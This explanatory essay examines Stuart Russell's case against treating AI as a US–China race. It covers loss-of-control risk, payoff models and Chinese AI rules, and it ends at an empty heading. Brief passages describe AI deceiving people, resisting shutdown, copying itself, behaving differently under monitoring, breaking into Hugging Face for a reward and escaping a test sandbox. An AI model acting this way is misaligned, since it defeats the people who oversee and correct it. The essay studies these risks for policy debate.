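# Stuart Russell's argument against framing AI as a US–China arms race

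## What does Stuart Russell object to in talk of a US–China AI race?

Stuart Russell is a British-born computer scientist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1986. With Peter Norvig he wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and some of the people now running AI companies probably learned the subject from it. The first edition ended with a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. Russell told the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) that he began to take that question seriously during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, when he thought a way to build human-level machines might be emerging. In 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on keeping such machines under human control. Since 2025 he has also attacked the idea that the United States and China are in a race to build them.

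Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, and most of Russell's work concerns this danger. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he asked how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

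The statement also explains how people could lose control of AI. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, a capable enough machine will pursue the wrong thing, and it may prevent human interference, acquire resources or deceive people because these help it reach the objective. The danger comes from the machine's competence and doesn't depend on consciousness, which Russell illustrates with a person losing at chess to a better program. He thinks large language models make the problem worse, because developers train them to imitate people and nobody can tell what objectives they have absorbed in the process.

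### The race narrative

Russell rejects the story that the US and China are racing to AGI, that the winner will dominate, and that the US must therefore not slow down. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave a version of it in a Fox interview on 8 May 2025, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*: "The winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily." Earlier that day he had chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Cruz again linked the race to deregulation that September in an op-ed in The Highland County Press, *Will AI's Future be American?*, where he warned of a world of state surveillance if America lost and offered Congress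 a choice between "heavy-handed government regulation" and his own bill to loosen the rules for AI developers.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, supplied the claim about China that the argument relies on. In a 2025 podcast, covered in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says the US needs to go compete on AI chips*, he called the Chinese competition "underregulated". On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for its companies. Hours later he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports both remarks and the relevant context that Washington was barring Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, a market Huang valued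 at $50 billion.

Donald Trump made the race official policy. The first sentence of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes America as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump still spoke of a race in July 2026, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger (2026) quotes the remark with dismay in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

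A country could believe all this and still inspect its own AI laboratories. The step from "we must win" to "we must not regulate" assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow development meaningfully, and that the extra speed helps national security more than the lost safety harms it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that all three assumptions are wrong. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race. Russell makes a more basic objection, that the race framing misdescribes China.

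### How it took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of the rise of the US–China AI race narrative. It draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of that narrative, so its quotations probably favor their view, but much of what it reports is easy to check.

The fear of falling behind China in AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind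 Chinese competitors. In 2021, a US national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, argued for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a more specific belief spread among officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Under Joe Biden this belief supported more government intervention, above all the effort to keep advanced chips out of China, but under Donald Trump rivalry with China became a reason to intervene less. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks said it proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

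Opponents of state laws had already used the argument. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a campaign website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that later raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) attributed the repeated calls to "beat China" largely to the industry itself, which by then had direct access to the White House through Sacks.

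People have used the idea of a race to justify both restricting the chip trade and leaving AI companies alone, so it is only loosely tied to any particular policy. The narrative could still be true. People with money at stake can be right, and Transformer grants that some believers are sincere.

The goal of the race has also changed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, which makes the race a contest over market share. At Cruz's hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith likewise said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November 2026, the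 day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

### What Russell said in December 2025

Russell makes his bluntest statement on the subject about 75 minutes into a podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Bartlett had just quoted Huang and presented the accelerationists' argument that if America does not build AGI, China will. The accelerationists are the Silicon Valley faction that wants AGI as soon as possible.

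Russell replied that the US–China race was another version of the race AI companies are already in with each other. Everyone knows that "this race is heading off a cliff", but they all keep running and wonder why nobody else stops, which he called "nuts". He said Huang was "either reflecting or perhaps promoting" a view he hears in Washington, that China has no AI rules and that any American rule would only slow America down. Russell called this "a completely false narrative", because China's regulations are "actually quite strict, even compared to European Union". He said Beijing forbids systems that could escape human control and cares more about spreading AI tools through its economy than about being first to AGI.

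Russell applied the word "false" only to the picture of an unregulated China and to the conclusion about American rules that people draw from it. He did not deny that the two countries compete. He said China has its own "version of the race", one about productivity.

He was less fair to Trump. Russell said that the president was echoing Huang's view that the US must be the one to create AGI, and that the administration's stated policy was to "dominate the world". The Action Plan's phrase is dominance *in artificial intelligence*, which is a large ambition but a different one, and some of Trump's own advisers had little interest in AGI. Russell's objection applies directly to people who want America to reach AGI first. It is much weaker against those who want to sell more American chips and software, except where they too use China as a reason to avoid regulation.

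When the conversation turned to weapons China might want for use against Taiwan, Russell called weapons "a separate matter" and went back to economics and control. There is reason to treat weapons separately, since evidence that the Chinese military is buying AI does not show that China is racing to AGI, and a government can want better drones without wanting a machine it cannot switch off. But doing so sets aside what many believers in the race care about most, and Cruz warned about military as well as economic dominance. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work is also unlikely to be kept out of military planning. Russell himself, in his 2023 Senate statement, raised the possibility that AI systems would gain access to autonomous weapons and missile systems.

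### From the Senate statement to New Delhi

Russell did not always argue in these terms. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the Senate statement that December he mentioned China once, without reference to a race. He worried that chatbots might gradually make their users more hostile to China, "making a nuclear war more and more likely for no good reason". The closing paragraph contains an early form of his later argument. He wrote that "every state has a clear interest" in keeping AI safe and under human control, and that agreement should therefore be possible, as it had been on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear safety.

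By July 2025, Russell was addressing the race directly. Days after Trump released the Action Plan, he said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that he hoped to reduce "the arms race mentality where everyone is trying to be the first" to build superintelligent machines. Jin (2025), who interviewed him for *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, took this as advice to developers, but "everyone" could also include governments. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at the conference said the first line of Trump's plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

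Russell's January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt shows that his objection is not really about China. Asked whether Europe needed its own powerful models to avoid depending on the US and China, he said that depended on whether one thinks Europe must build a technology that could wipe out humanity. He added that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI, citing the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize.

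At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Russell again spoke of an "arms race", but he meant one between companies, so he was not contradicting his statement two months earlier that Washington's race story was false. He told AFP's Forster, in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, that the heads of the biggest AI companies understood the danger and that it was up to governments to pull the brakes. In remarks quoted by Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, he said each of those executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let this go on.

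Russell objects that Washington has adopted as national strategy the same logic that traps AI companies in a race with each other. A government, unlike a chief executive, has the power to make every company under its jurisdiction slow down together. Russell has insisted for years that the company race is real, and he wants governments to stop it. The fact that a race is happening does not imply that your side should try to win it.

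His testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is in some tension with this position. Russell testified on 4 May 2026 as an expert for Musk, at $5,000 an hour. He said that leaders of AI companies feared they were in a race they "couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He also told the court that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead over everyone else, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by SecurityWeek. Applied to countries instead of companies, that claim is very nearly Cruz's premise. Russell can hold both views because he thinks nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so building it first would not give anyone a system they could use. If someone did solve the control problem, though, his testimony would suggest that coming first matters a great deal.

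Later in 2026 he talked mostly about controlling AI. When OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, he said it was "about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In November he warned in an Estonian interview that freely downloadable models could within a year pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, since users can remove the safeguards, according to Daily Baltic's summary, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). That warning applies especially to Chinese developers, who, Huang said in August 2025, make the vast majority of the leading open models.

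## Why does he say that no country can win a race to superintelligence?

Russell's case against racing is about what the winner would have at the end of it. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that countries are recognising that "everyone loses if AI systems become uncontrollable", and that the United States is to some extent "the odd one out". Written as numbered steps, his argument goes like this:

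1. A system much more capable than people, pursuing objectives of its own, will get its way.
2. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people would keep control of such a system.
3. Racing to build it leaves less time to learn how.
4. So whoever builds it first loses, along with everyone else.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises allow. If nobody can guarantee control, the winner might lose control, but a country willing to take that risk could still choose to race. The argument therefore depends a lot on how large the risk is.

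Russell supports the first premise by comparing our position to that of gorillas. The human line split from theirs a few million years ago, he told Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO, and gorillas now have no say in whether they continue to exist because humans are much smarter. He defines intelligence as the ability to bring about what you want in the world, so when two sides want different things, the more intelligent one tends to prevail. When people suggest simply pulling the plug, he replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such a machine might respond by copying itself across the internet, breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuading people to leave it running.

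But engineers choose how to build AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Russell thinks engineers could build a superintelligent machine whose only purpose is to further human interests. The gorilla comparison shows what happens if they fail, and the argument needs the second premise to show that they probably would.

Russell fears that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, and his evidence is that developers don't understand what they are making. They adjust about a trillion numbers in a network until its behaviour looks right. He compares this to tuning a chain-link fence that covers a thousand square miles, at night with the lights off. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested. As an example of AI knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, they cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model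 hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That loss of control was temporary, unlike the one Russell fears, because OpenAI could still investigate afterwards and publish a report.

The third premise is about timing. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels describes a podcast in which Russell distinguished two moments. One is the loss-of-control transition, after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". The other comes earlier, when the time left before that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If uncontrollable AI were five years away and a solution ten, it would already be too late, though nothing would look wrong yet. Russell said most of the people he talks to think this earlier moment has already passed.

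A race shortens the time left before superintelligence arrives, which slowing down would lengthen. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to do further damage by drawing money and researchers away from safety, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

Russell overstates how little the companies do about control. On the podcast he said their staff tell him they are "not really even working on" it. But he had earlier told Bartlett that each company has a safety division, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind take the problem more seriously than some others. His complaint then was that these divisions cannot stop a release. He has also misjudged the pace of progress. In late 2025 he told Whitworth that language models may have "reached pretty much the plateau", but by the 2026 podcast he was saying that the newer reasoning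 models in principle "have no formal limits". Faster progress strengthens his argument, since it leaves less time to solve control.

### How much risk would be tolerable?

Russell told Bartlett that society accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance per year that a nuclear plant will melt down, and that the best plants reach one in ten million. He thinks the limit for human extinction should be lower because extinction would be far worse. He also looked at natural dangers such as giant asteroids, which he puts at very roughly one extinction-level event in 500 million years. He settled on a limit of one in 100 million per year, and wants developers to prove that the risk of extinction or loss of control is below that.

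He sets this against the estimates of people who run AI companies. He told Bartlett that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction at up to 25% and that Elon Musk puts it at 30%. Whitworth gives 25% for Amodei, 20% for Musk and 10% for Google's Sundar Pichai. On the 2026 podcast, Russell gave a range of 10% to 50%. Some of the companies' employees talk in similar terms. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

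These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which need not mean extinction. The company heads' figures are also totals over an unstated period, while Russell's limit is annual. Spread over ten years, a 25% risk comes to about 2.8% a year, nearly three million times his limit. Even if the company heads were overestimating the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be thousands of times his limit.

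A better objection is that nobody knows the actual risk. Russell calls the 25% figure "a seat of the pants guess". He dislikes giving his own probability of doom because he thinks that is for aliens in a bar betting on humanity, whereas people can change the result. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by analysing components, backups and operating procedures, but AI developers cannot yet do anything similar. Russell's limit therefore mainly places a burden of proof on developers, and a developer who can't say whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion has not met it.

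### From company heads to governments

Russell uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why company heads carry on anyway. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. This is the trap he described in New Delhi, in which no chief executive can disarm alone. On the 2026 podcast he said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said that year that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. One company head told him that governments would probably not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that such a disaster was the best case.

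Russell makes the same comparison in another interview, The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the model to the race to AGI.

The prisoner's dilemma between AI companies applies only partly to countries. Investors can replace a chief executive who slows down, but a large country that holds back cannot be replaced and still has its army, its industry and its existing AI. But countries, unlike companies, have no government above them to make them all stop at once. Whether two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma at all depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

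### A worked example

The payoffs here are invented. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 70. If one races alone and people keep control of the AI, the racer gets 100 and its rival 20. If both race and control holds, each has an even chance of coming first, so each gets 60 on average. If anyone races, there is a probability p of catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. One country's expected payoffs are then:

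| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 70 | 20 × (1 − p) |
| **Race** | 100 × (1 − p) | 60 × (1 − p) |

If its rival holds back, a country does better by racing only when 100 × (1 − p) is more than 70, which means p is below 0.3. If its rival races, it does better by racing at any p below 1. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.3. Above 0.3 they are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise prefers to race. At p = 0.4, for example, a country expects 60 from racing alone, less than the 70 it gets if both hold back.

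Zero is a high score for the end of humanity, since it is only 20 points worse than losing the race. If catastrophe scores −1,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 2.7%. (Compared with mutual restraint, a lone winner gains 30 points and a catastrophe loses 1,070 points, so the threshold is 30 / (30 + 1,070).) *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gets similar results from a slightly different model, in which the threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

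Every estimate that Russell quotes from company heads is well above 2.7%. If governments believed those estimates and scored catastrophe this way, neither would want to cheat on an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. That would make a deal much easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other to comply.

The example is a much weaker argument for stopping alone. If the other side will race anyway, catastrophe is just as likely whether or not you join, so joining at least gives you a chance at the prize.

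This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which contradicts Russell's third premise. Suppose one racer creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and two racers, with less time for safety, create a 15% risk. If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, holding back is worth −82 and joining the race −99, so holding back is better even if the rival races. If the second racer raised the risk only to 13%, racing would be better again. In the comments under the LessWrong essay, its author accepts that holding back can also be the best choice whatever the rival does if a misaligned AI built by the loser could cause catastrophe too. The case for holding back alone depends on how much danger a second racer adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

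### Could a careful leader solve control first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that staying ahead could make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that a "healthy lead" would let America "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious objection to the third premise, because a country two years ahead can slow down without losing its lead, though one only two weeks ahead probably can't.

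The lead would have to be long enough to make AI safe. In the more hopeful of two futures that Anthropic describes, America leads by 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Russell told Bartlett he would accept a 50-year pause to work out how to make AI safe and how society could flourish alongside it. If he is even roughly right about the difficulty, two years is not enough. Aschenbrenner expected the extra safety research to happen during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, so decades of research might fit into months. Even if they did, people would be relying on safety research done by machines whose goals they could not yet check.

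Rendall and colleagues see two dangers in a race besides loss of control. America might be overtaken, since at most one country can come first, and the race might lead to war. An AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage if it cancelled a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by locating the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. A government that saw this coming might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless software, but they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

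Some experts think no such advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Coming first would then be worth less than the racers believe, but if Fearon is wrong, the months before one side wins would be the most dangerous. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the lead is decisive and the rival does nothing while it grows.

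### Advantages short of superintelligence

Russell's argument applies to AI that nobody can control. People can control many weaker systems well enough to use them, and those systems already bring power. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that AI portends "a profound reordering of the determinants of global military power". The no-winner argument does not rebut this, because a country can win a contest over drones or cyberattacks.

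Russell himself describes a way the race could have an economic winner. He told Bartlett that if American companies controlled AGI that did factory work, farming and office work, every country except possibly North Korea could become "a kind of a client state of American AI companies". That holds only if the companies keep control of the AGI, but it shows why the Chinese or Indian government might be reluctant to stay out of the race.

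There is also no clear line between AI that is useful and AI that is too capable to control. Russell puts the economic value of AGI at $15 quadrillion and compares it to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer. A government could accept all his premises and still build a slightly more capable system because the earlier ones were beneficial. His argument implies that everyone should stop at some point but doesn't establish where, so he also needs his argument about the burden of proof.

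### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

Russell's most difficult opponent is Amodei, who agrees that people could lose control of AI but still wants America to stay ahead. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that the dangers Amodei describes include swarms of armed autonomous drones and a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that sees everything its subjects do. He is especially worried about China because it is already an autocracy with high-tech surveillance.

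Amodei's company, Anthropic, lobbies accordingly. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in developing AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but a government with total surveillance would still be a disaster.

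Amodei's claim implies that losing the race would be much worse than the worked example assumed. Suppose a Chinese victory is worth −500 to America instead of 20. The average for two racers, if control holds, then drops from 60 to −200. The threshold between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game doesn't change, because it depends only on how much a lone winner gains and how bad a catastrophe would be. But America would need much more confidence in China before holding back. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, scored at −1,000, restraint was the better choice if America thought China was at least 31% likely to hold back too. That minimum now rises to 77%. Amodei's fear is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification of any agreement, but a poor reason to prefer a race to an agreement that America could verify.

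Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. And Amodei's own warnings about losing control make it hard to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

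A lead is also hard to keep. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If Chinese companies can learn this much from American models, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

Amodei and Russell have moved closer together. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) doubts that the two countries can slow down but argues that they can make the race safer without America having to trust China. Russell and Amodei both want coordinated limits, and they differ mainly on what America should do without them. Amodei would protect its lead, while Russell's demand that developers prove their systems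 safe makes no exception for a country whose rival is still building. How much that would set America back depends on what China is trying to build.

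## Is he right that China takes AI safety seriously and is not racing to AGI?

Russell's picture of China comes down to four claims:

1. China's AI rules are strict, even beside the European Union's.
2. Those rules forbid systems that could escape human control.
3. China's main aim is diffusion, the spread of existing AI tools through its economy, and not to be first to AGI.
4. Chinese scientists and officials share his concern about loss of control.

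He made the first three claims to Bartlett in a few sentences, without naming a law or a document. According to the transcript of The Diary Of A CEO, he said only that China's government "has explicitly acknowledged the need", apparently for regulation, when it came to official concern. Testing the claims therefore means looking for the texts he could have had in mind.

### How strict are the rules?

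Russell discussed Chinese AI regulation well before he attacked the race narrative. In a 2023 podcast for the World Economic Forum, he said China had announced rules that some people read as "not just a pause, but a ban on large language models". The draft rules required AI systems to output true information. Language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, so Russell thought a company running one would be "violating the regulation every two seconds".

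The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 without the ban. They only require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. Providers must also exclude content that the state prohibits, and those whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model in private without breaking them.

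Chinese language models have since flourished. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, the commentator Zhou Li (2026) writes that it ranked fourth among the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared.

China does regulate AI, and a Chinese company has to satisfy the authorities before it launches a public chatbot. But the authorities mostly aren't checking for the dangers that worry Russell. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that China's first two sets of AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, require providers to evaluate the "safety/security" of their algorithms. The purpose was to stop content that is politically sensitive or infringes citizens' rights. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety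 and security, so a censorship rule can sound like a rule against AI escaping human control.

China controls political content far more tightly than the EU does, but the EU's AI Act covers much more than China's rules. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and takes effect in stages. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the EU's code of practice for those developers lists loss of control as one of them. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into one, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

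Russell is right that China regulates AI, but he overstates the comparison with Europe. Chinese commentators seem to regard Europe's rules, not their own, as the strict ones. In a July 2026 commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, Zhong Yan complained that Europe's strict regulation was bad for innovation and that America paid too little attention to safety.

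### Do the rules forbid AI that could escape control?

Russell told Bartlett that China's regulations are "very clear" that "you can't build AI systems that could escape human control". These are the main texts he could have meant, together with one that appeared after the interview:

| Text | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (from 2022) | Binding | Online content, citizens' rights |
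| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content, accuracy, registration |
| Ethical norms by a Science Ministry committee (2021) | Soft law | Keeping AI under human control |
| Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Declaration | Keeping AI under human control |
| AI safety framework (2024, expanded 2025) | Voluntary | Many risks, including loss of control |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidelines | Unsafe or improper behaviour by agents |

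The binding rules deal mainly with content, and the texts about loss of control are not binding law. Russell's claim runs the two together.

The safety framework fits his description best. Its first version appeared in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. It raised the possibility of a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. In September 2025, three months before Russell's interview, the regulator released an expanded version that described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained the principle as a guard against threats to human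 survival, including an "AI breaking loose".

Governments seldom write so plainly about this danger. But the framework is voluntary, so the principle doesn't make anything illegal, and a developer can endorse it and still build whatever it likes.

The 2026 guidelines are more practical. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines cover how people run agents but don't limit how capable a model a company may train. Chinese standards also allow developers to hire outside safety assessors, but Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

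Official guidance also has not stopped China's best models from evading controls. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, or closed testing environment, belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things, but one would expect a real prohibition to address such behaviour.

Russell's claim about a ban is therefore overstated. China's government has declared that AI must stay under human control, but its binding rules do not forbid companies from building AI that might escape that control.

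### What Chinese scientists think

Russell's claim that China takes AI safety seriously is better supported when applied to its scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people. He and his co-authors argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". According to Sheehan, Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

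Andrew Yao teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He has raised AI safety in public talks since about 2020. In a 2023 paper, he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned of human extinction and called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author, Xue Lan, chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.

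These people have more influence in China than their equivalents do in America. Sheehan explains that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives often dominate the debate in Washington. But Chinese scientists don't all agree. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. By then, China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research.

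The concern has since become more specific. In a lecture on 20 November 2026, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued, much as Russell does, that AI can be dangerous without being conscious. He said that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He blamed reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding good results, for favouring outcomes over safe conduct.

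Xiao (2026) reports in *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* that Fang proposed four limits. An AI may make plans but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not set up a loop that keeps acquiring more, and use tools but not extend its own permissions. People could still approve self-improving AI under these limits, so they would fall well short of the halt Russell would like.

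Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an Industry Ministry centre, takes a similar position in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026), an essay for the state newspaper Guangming Daily. Fan wants AGI, provided that people can observe it, constrain it and trace what it has done. He argues that safety has to be part of its structure, and doubts that developers can build AGI first and add guardrails later, because models may behave differently when they detect monitoring.

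### What officials are afraid of

The Party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system in July 2024, in the policy document of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Sheehan points out that the call appears alongside measures on food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. The leadership evidently had large-scale accidents or threats in mind, but it was unclear which ones, and an official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy rather than runaway AI.

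Xi was more direct two years later, when he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But that September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on other dangers. The Straits Times' report emphasises his warning that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, while The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) emphasises the risk he saw to the Party's hold on power.

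In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines. She notes that China had just dismissed American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering". In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), Puel likewise sees Chinese AI policy as inseparable from keeping the Party in control.

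These fears only partly overlap with Russell's. A government afraid of losing political control has good reason to distrust an AI that obeys nobody, but it also has reason to want a very powerful AI that obeys the Party. Russell's argument gives it a reason to hesitate only if it believes that such obedience is technically unachievable.

### The *Qiushi* article

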